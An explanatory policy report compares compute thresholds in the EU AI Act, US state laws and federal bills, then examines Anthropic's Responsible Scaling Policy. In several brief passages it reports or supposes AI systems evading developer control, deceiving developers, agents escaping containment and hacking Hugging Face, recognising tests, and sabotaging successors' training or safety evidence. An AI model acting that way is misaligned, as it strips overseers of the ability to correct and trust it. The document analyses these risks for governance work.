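| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25, presumed | None | Matches the most advanced models, or the Commission designates it | Applies since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue a year for "large" | Foundation model | In effect since January 2026 |
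| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Foundation model with a link to New York; research exemption for universities | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Foundation model | Mostly takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None | Classified test of cyber capability | In effect, voluntary |
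| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months for "large" | Foundation model in interstate or foreign commerce | Pending bill |

### Working out the compute

Engineers have a simple formula for estimating the training compute of a language model:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

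Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of one that Meta released in 2024:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

In Europe, this is a general-purpose model because it generates language and its training compute is well above 10^23 FLOP. It is below the 10^25 threshold, so the law does not presume that it poses systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it as a model that does. It is far too small to be a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, or under the FRONTIER Act.

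Meta's largest model of that year had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This is almost four times the European threshold, so a developer that placed such a model on the EU market would have to notify the Commission and either accept the extra duties or contest them. It could now reasonably argue that a model of this size no longer matches the most advanced models. In the United States, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act would impose no duties for this model, because it reaches only 38 per cent of their threshold. The developer would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. The Sanders-Casar bill's pause, which starts at 10^25, would apply to this model but not to the smaller one.

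The executive order uses a hacking test, not the formula, to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." Both models are much weaker than the ones that prompted the order, so neither is likely to qualify.

The distinction between the two models matters more if the developer releases them as open source. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties if their licence allows free use and modification, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If both models were released this way, the smaller one could qualify, but the larger one could not unless the Commission accepted that it posed no systemic risk.

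The formula can give badly wrong answers for some designs. Many recent models contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of these groups for each token. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would make the model a frontier model in California. The correct count, using only the active parameters, is 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

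A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the time they ran. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 18 days to reach 10^25 operations and six months to reach 10^26. This method works for any design, but outsiders rarely know how many chips a company used or how efficiently they ran.

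Both methods need a rule about which operations count. The three state laws count those used in the first training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). A developer might therefore finish the first run at 9 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold months later while training the model to solve mathematics problems. The state laws do not mention synthetic data (training text that one model writes for another), so it is uncertain whether a small model's total includes the operations a larger model used to generate that data. The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's presumption refers only to floating point. If developers switched to integer arithmetic to save energy, a literal reading of the EU text could exclude those operations.

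### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The American state laws treat any model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model, whether or not it is dangerous. Their definition of catastrophic risk does not affect which models they cover, but it determines what developers have to assess and, in part, which incidents they have to report.

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in practically the same way. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the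 control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. California and New York also specify that a fall in share value is not property damage, so a chatbot error that reduced its owner's market value by $2 billion would not count.

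The statutes give exact figures for the size of the harm but not for its probability. They don't specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50 people is "material", or whether the answer changes if 50 million people are at risk. Developers have to judge this themselves, and two careful developers could reach different answers from the same test results.

The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader. It covers risks that arise from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of victims, and the harm need not come from a single incident.

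| Risk that a model will... | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a novice expert help with a virus that kills 60 people | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, if the help is not publicly available | Systemic |
| Help a criminal, who directs every step, write malware that does $2 billion in damage | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic, if the malware is a "cyber weapon" and the help is not publicly available | Probably systemic |
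| Worsen the depression of 100,000 users over a year | Not catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Possibly systemic |

The malware case exposes a gap in the state laws. Their list of weapons leaves out cyber weapons, and their clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore wouldn't cover an attack by a hacker who supervised the model closely. The FRONTIER Act closes most of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list.

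However, the bill replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", which could weaken it. If a rival company had already released a model that gave the same help with a biological weapon, a developer could argue that the help was publicly available and that its own model therefore added no catastrophic risk. The bill's separate exclusion for public information avoids this problem because it doesn't count information that comes only from foundation models as public. The assistance clause could include the same qualification.

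The bill would also require developers to report more incidents. Under the state laws, a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill drops the injury requirement. A case like the one where OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face would therefore be easier to classify as reportable, even if nobody was hurt.

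An "imminent catastrophic risk" would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, so the bill's definition of the term needs more work. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is defined as a chance of future harm, and that chance can be present today even if the harm is years away. Under a literal reading, almost any catastrophic risk would be imminent. The drafters presumably meant that the harm must be close, and they could make this clear by applying "present or impending" to the harm instead of the risk.

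## Why do thresholds go out of date, and how can they be revised?

A threshold in a statute stays fixed while the technology changes. The threshold is 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. As developers spend more on training, these thresholds cover more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Meanwhile, better methods let models below the threshold do things that only larger ones could do before. Raising the threshold exempts the ageing large models, but also some of the capable smaller ones.

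### More models above the line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, in a list that runs to mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are estimated to have used more than 10^26.

These figures are rough because Epoch AI often has to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move several of the 33 models across the threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments rely on the figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

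Only 12 developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator therefore has far fewer companies than models to deal with.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers will grow. They assume that total AI compute rises about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it goes into training models for release. They divide this compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, then count how many models exceed each threshold. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

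| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because they had fitted the model to data from those same years.

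Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 notable models above the higher threshold, 10^26, by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. By 2030 the middle forecast is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. This forecast and the previous one are not independent, since both draw on Epoch AI's database. But they would have to be badly wrong for 10^26 to remain a threshold that only a few models exceed.

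### Less compute for the same ability

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months.

Suppose that a certain dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10^25 operations. Two years contain three periods of eight months, so at the middle estimate a developer could then reach the same ability with

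$$10^{25} \times 2^{-24/8} = 1.25 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, an eighth of the original figure. At the fast end of the range the answer is about 3.6 × 10^23, and at the slow end about 3 × 10^24. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example used 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line. If a developer spent the same compute with methods two years newer, the result would match an older model trained with 5 × 10^25, well above the line.

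Kumar and Manning note that the largest training runs have grown by four to five times a year over the past decade, or 16 to 25 times every two years. Over two years, a regulator would have to raise the European threshold to about 2 × 10^26 to keep it the same distance from the largest model, but lower it to about 1.25 × 10^24 to keep it at the same level of ability. These figures differ by a factor of more than 100, so regulators can't sensibly update the threshold until they decide what it is for.

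Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold might need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly. The same ability may become less dangerous as defenders adopt AI and society adapts, and experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless. They also point out that a lower threshold would cover start-ups and academics, who would find the duties hard to afford.

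Three techniques weaken the link between training compute and ability further.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's skill from a short training run. A recital in the EU's Act suggests counting the compute used to generate this synthetic data, but that adds little to the total. A teacher with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^22 operations to write 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the European threshold. Training the teacher took much more compute, and the recital does not mention adding that to the student's total.

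Reinforcement learning and other training after the main run (pretraining) can also make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At those rates, a model pretrained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. They nevertheless advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute. That advice is less sound now, because developers increasingly improve their models through post-training, a finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026 according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The state laws count post-training compute, which seems right, although the count will still understate how much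 post-training improves a model.

Finally, reasoning models use extra compute at run time to work through a problem at length before they answer. This compute is used each time someone runs the model, so it doesn't count toward the training total. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores because a high score might reflect long thinking instead of a large training run.

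### Words that move

A statute's terms can go out of date even if its text doesn't change. Few people would now accept exam results like GPT-4's as proof of AGI, and models have since nearly solved the ARC-AGI puzzles without settling whether AGI has been achieved.

Changing the definition of AGI after a machine passes a test for it, which people sometimes call moving the goalposts, can be honest, because the test's designers may learn only then that it measures less than they hoped. If a statute passed in 2026 uses the term "AGI" and comes before a court in 2031, the court would have to decide whether the term means what the legislature had in mind or what experts mean by then. A drafter could avoid the question by naming a particular test and version, but the law would then depend on a benchmark that models might solve within months, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

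The EU's AI Act compares models with "the most advanced", which Heim and Koessler read as a group that changes over time, since lawmakers who meant the leading models of a particular year would have named the year. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged to that group in 2025 but may no longer, yet the presumption at 10^25 FLOP will still apply to models of their size until someone changes the threshold.

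### Is compute worth keeping?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 per cent in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

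These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare models by parameter count. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 160 billion if it trains on 20 times as many tokens. Hooker's evidence does show that a threshold based on parameters alone would work badly.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's compute to its errors in predicting the next piece of text. They predict those errors fairly well, but they do not reliably predict when a model will gain a specific ability, such as planning a cyberattack. Hooker concludes that nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold over a larger or smaller number.

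She also cites a threshold that worked badly, the lower one of 10^23 that President Biden's 2023 order set for models trained mainly on biological data. One model soon exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data below half of a model's training data.

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, a role they think Hooker overlooks. The company that rents out the chips can help verify how much compute a developer reports, and using less compute to avoid the rules will usually produce a weaker model. Once the filter has picked out a model, tests of its abilities should determine which precautions it needs, and the developer should be able to drop them if the model is harmless.

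Hooker would keep compute as one measure in a wider index of risk, and Heim and Koessler would also add other measures if compute became less informative. They disagree about whether to start with the index or with compute alone. An index that includes benchmark results comes too late to make a developer secure its computers for the training run. But regulators who use compute alone will never examine a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

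Later evidence supports Hooker's view that more training does not reliably mean more ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. This weakens the argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most compute.

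A filter only has to include the models that matter, though, not rank them correctly. In 2025, the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market. All three are on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, so the European filter probably caught them. The American threshold of 10^26 is less reassuring, because only Claude Opus 4 has an estimate above it, and that estimate is speculative.

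One of Hooker's objections no longer holds. In July 2024 she objected that no deployed model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the American threshold did not cover any existing danger. Grok-3 crossed that threshold seven months later.

The defence may not last either. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that each increase in compute brings a smaller gain, so developers with modest budgets may eventually come close to the leaders. If so, a compute threshold would no longer confine powerful AI to a few developers, and governments would need to monitor many more systems or find something else to regulate. For now, the evidence favours keeping a compute threshold, provided that regulators can also cover a dangerous model that falls below it, as the European Commission can.

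### Who can change the number

| Approach | Who decides | How fast | Main error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | Months, once it acts | Covers too many models while it waits |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after an annual review | A year or more | Out of date in either direction |
| FRONTIER Act | An official in the Commerce Department, upwards only | Months, after public comment | Misses small but dangerous models |
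| S. 2938 | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | No set time | The number never changes |
| Line tied to the largest model | A formula | Automatic | Drops models that are still dangerous |
| Line based on company spending | Whoever sets the figure | Depends on the law | Misses dangerous models from cheap laboratories |

#### Europe

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when they no longer reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, and is much quicker than passing a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this process as a model and also suggests regularly convening a panel of experts to revise the limits.

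The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but gives less guidance on whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to track what models can do. More efficient hardware changes how many companies can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but not what that model can do.

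Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral would clearly benefit, since two of its models are just above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

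In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the code of practice made a legal argument for acting. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so they had written the code on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on that risk. They warned that the threshold might soon cover many others. They suggested raising it, giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, using thresholds that take account of capability, and announcing that the Commission would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier.

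Raising the compute threshold is safer in Europe than in the United States, because the Commission can still designate a model below it that proves dangerous, but this depends on designation working in practice. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

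Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold in April, although observers expected tens of models to cross the existing one within months. The Commission had held the power to change it for well over a year. A fast procedure is of limited use if officials can't agree on how to use it. The delay does help developers, who can plan a long training run without worrying that the rules will change halfway through.

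#### The United States

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes. This keeps an official from quietly widening or narrowing the law, but a recommendation may have to wait for a legislative session and could be blocked by lobbying. If California does change its threshold, companies will lose some of the convenience of having the same test in three states, unless New York and Illinois make the same change.

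The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The official would make any increase through a rule, after public comment, so that the thresholds cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

This power only to raise the threshold helps as the number of large models grows, but not as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help a novice make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover models of that size. A state might not be able to cover them itself, because the bill also limits what states can require. The sponsors may want to reassure small companies that an official can't suddenly bring them into the law. They could do that and still allow a reduction when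 a named test shows a serious danger, perhaps one that expires unless Congress confirms it.

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would let the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but Biometric Update reports that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Such a resolution has to pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, as an ordinary bill does, so the procedure adds little beyond an expert proposal for Congress to consider. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force legislators to reconsider the threshold.

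Biden's order was more flexible than any of these because it told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical thresholds regularly, without a vote. Heim and Koessler recommended a check at least every couple of months. But the next president revoked the order, along with its thresholds, in January 2025.

### Lines that move by themselves

A law can avoid most of these delays by tying the threshold to the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe one version, in which a regulator finds the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady number of new models, about 15 a year, which an agency can hire staff for. Epoch AI uses a similar rule in its research, defining a "frontier model" as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out.

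Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3, 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. With Grok-3 as the largest model, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations. A new model the size of GPT-4.5 would be above it, and one the size of GPT-4o would be below it. If one company then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and its competitors could train models larger than Grok-3 but below that level without any duties.

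A developer would also need to know its rivals' compute, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence. A regulator with the power to demand companies' figures could publish the current threshold without revealing who had trained the largest model. An upper limit would prevent the threshold from rising above the compute used to train models that tests had shown to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler agree that officials should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold.

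Hooker prefers to rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent each year. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and rises with wages. The comparison is imperfect, because relative poverty depends on what other people earn, whereas a model that can help design a virus is dangerous whether or not better models exist. The size of the group also depends on which models count, so the percentage is meaningless without a careful definition of the whole population. Epoch AI's middle forecast for 2030 is 162 notable models with known compute, of which 5 to 10 per cent would be 8 to 16. If every small model on the internet counted, the group could run to thousands, and developers could push their largest model down the ranking by releasing many minor ones.

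Another proposal is to adjust the measure of compute for better algorithms. If a new method is four times as efficient as an older one, a model trained with the new method using 10^25 operations has an "effective compute" of 4 × 10^25 relative to the older method. This adjustment directly addresses falling compute requirements. However, researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use for the comparison, and a developer can measure the gain only after training. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but not yet for law.

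### Regulating the company

A law could instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on developing AI, whatever the size of their models. It would apply to everything those companies build, including distilled models, internal systems and groups of agents. Nobody would have to decide whether a later round of training had created a new model, and auditors could check the spending in the companies' accounts. Epoch AI's count suggests the law would cover few companies.

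The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover a company only if it also has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $5 billion on a series of very capable models, each just below that threshold, would have no duties under any of these measures. Dropping the compute test for the biggest spenders would close this gap.

Thresholds based on spending also go out of date. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the cost of the largest cluster of AI hardware grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. By then, a threshold of $1 billion over three years would cover many companies far from the frontier, and legislators would face the same choice between raising the threshold and enlarging the agency. The threshold would also miss a small laboratory that distilled a dangerous model from another developer's for a few million dollars. To cover such cases,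 a regulator needs the power to designate a particular model after testing it, however little its developer spent.

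## What do Anthropic's AI Safety Levels measure?

Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, rather than how much compute or money went into it. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

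The best-known part of the policy is its numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 the levels partly measured how advanced a model was, but since October 2024 they have measured the strictness of Anthropic's precautions instead. Anthropic may therefore apply ASL-3 protections to a model without having established that the model is dangerous.

### A ladder borrowed from laboratories

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle germs. Scientists can study harmless bacteria on an open bench, but they need sealed suits and a separate air supply to work with Ebola.

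In the first version of the policy, each level described a class of models and the precautions they needed. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls these "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic initially defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

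The comparison with biosafety is imperfect because microbiologists usually know which germ they are handling, whereas AI developers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the tests may be inconclusive.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, separated safeguards from capabilities, which a level had previously combined. "ASL" now referred only to groups of safeguards, while a new list of "capability thresholds" described the abilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, as it explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff instead had to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or be triggered by harmless abilities.

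The same version relaxed one of the original triggers. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a reason for closer study instead. That may well have been correct, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments when it changes a threshold it set itself.

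In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models that needed the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a serious problem for any numbered scale, because numbering implies that dangerous abilities arrive together and in a fixed order. A single number could not describe a model that was superb at AI research but mediocre at virology.

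### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed this threshold.

Anthropic had outlined its layered protections against misuse on its policy page in October 2024. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and the company vets organisations that need an exemption. Classifiers, smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous content, screen requests and answers in real time. Other programs look for misuse afterwards, and staff respond to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access and to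 plant fake weights that would expose an intruder.

Anthropic changed the ASL-3 standard shortly before first using it. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. A statute that required "ASL-3 protections" would therefore need to specify which version it meant, or the company could change the legal duty by editing its own policy.

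### From levels to arguments

Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. According to an appendix that remains in version 3.4, Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections on its existing models, but no longer uses them to specify what future models will need, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". A more capable Claude will not reach ASL-4, because the policy no longer defines that level.

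Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, including against particular kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates what this involves. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned anyway. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is weak reassurance because Claude is the system being assessed.

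An argument can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw when writing a checklist. But it is also a harder test for a developer to fail, because whether a harm is "likely to be mitigated" is a matter of judgement, while an auditor can check a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

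### The four thresholds

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
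| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use | The same for well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and subterfuge for disastrous sabotage to be plausible | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
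| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, external review | Strong argument covering powerful states, malicious staff and the AI itself |

The two weapons thresholds differ in whom the model would help. For existing types of weapon, Anthropic has in mind people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses this second threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

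"Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids a problem in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill whose test is whether a model's help is already publicly available. If every new model only had to be no worse than its rivals, each could be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them crossing the threshold. However, evaluators will find it increasingly hard to remember what a team could do with the tools of 2023.

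Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. A weapon that could kill 60 people would meet SB 53's threshold for deaths but might fall far short of the harms Anthropic means.

The threshold for misaligned systems depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal their actions. It also requires that sabotage by such a system could plausibly cause a lasting, substantial rise in the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training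 of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, and move back below it by taking that access away. The Sanders-Casar bill tests whether a system can disempower humanity, but doesn't specify in which setting. Anthropic's wording makes the setting part of the test, which fits the danger better, but only someone who can see how the company uses its models internally can apply it.

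None of the four thresholds is specifically about hacking. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why, although cyber operations had only ever been under assessment. They suggest that Anthropic may consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. A model whose only dangerous skill was hacking could therefore meet the NSA's classified test or reach OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

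### Replacing the researchers

The automated research threshold is meant to cover any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for it only in AI research. There are two ways to meet the threshold.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as "within a factor of 5". If these employees cost $1 billion a year, then on the natural reading, models that could do all their work would meet the threshold at $5 billion a year but not at $20 billion. Without the cost condition, a model could count even if it was far too expensive for anyone to use in place of people. The condition also means that a model can cross the threshold after its release just because it becomes cheaper to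 run.

The threshold applies if the models could do all of the research, even if Anthropic has not dismissed anyone. A model that did 95 per cent of the research and depended on people for the rest would not qualify this way, even if it had transformed the company. It could still qualify by the second route, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

### Doubling the rate of progress

By dramatic acceleration Anthropic means double the rate of progress, or as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Its example starts from a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these changes have the same effect as nine times as much compute:

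$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

A second year at the same rate multiplies the result by nine again:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one, because each year's improvement multiplies the last.

If compute still only tripled in this example, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so AI would have to make methods improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

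Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, Anthropic points out, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the pace of progress had actually increased by a factor of 1.9. People may exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and even a very productive researcher has to wait for experiments to run.

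Faster progress meets the threshold only if the rate is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

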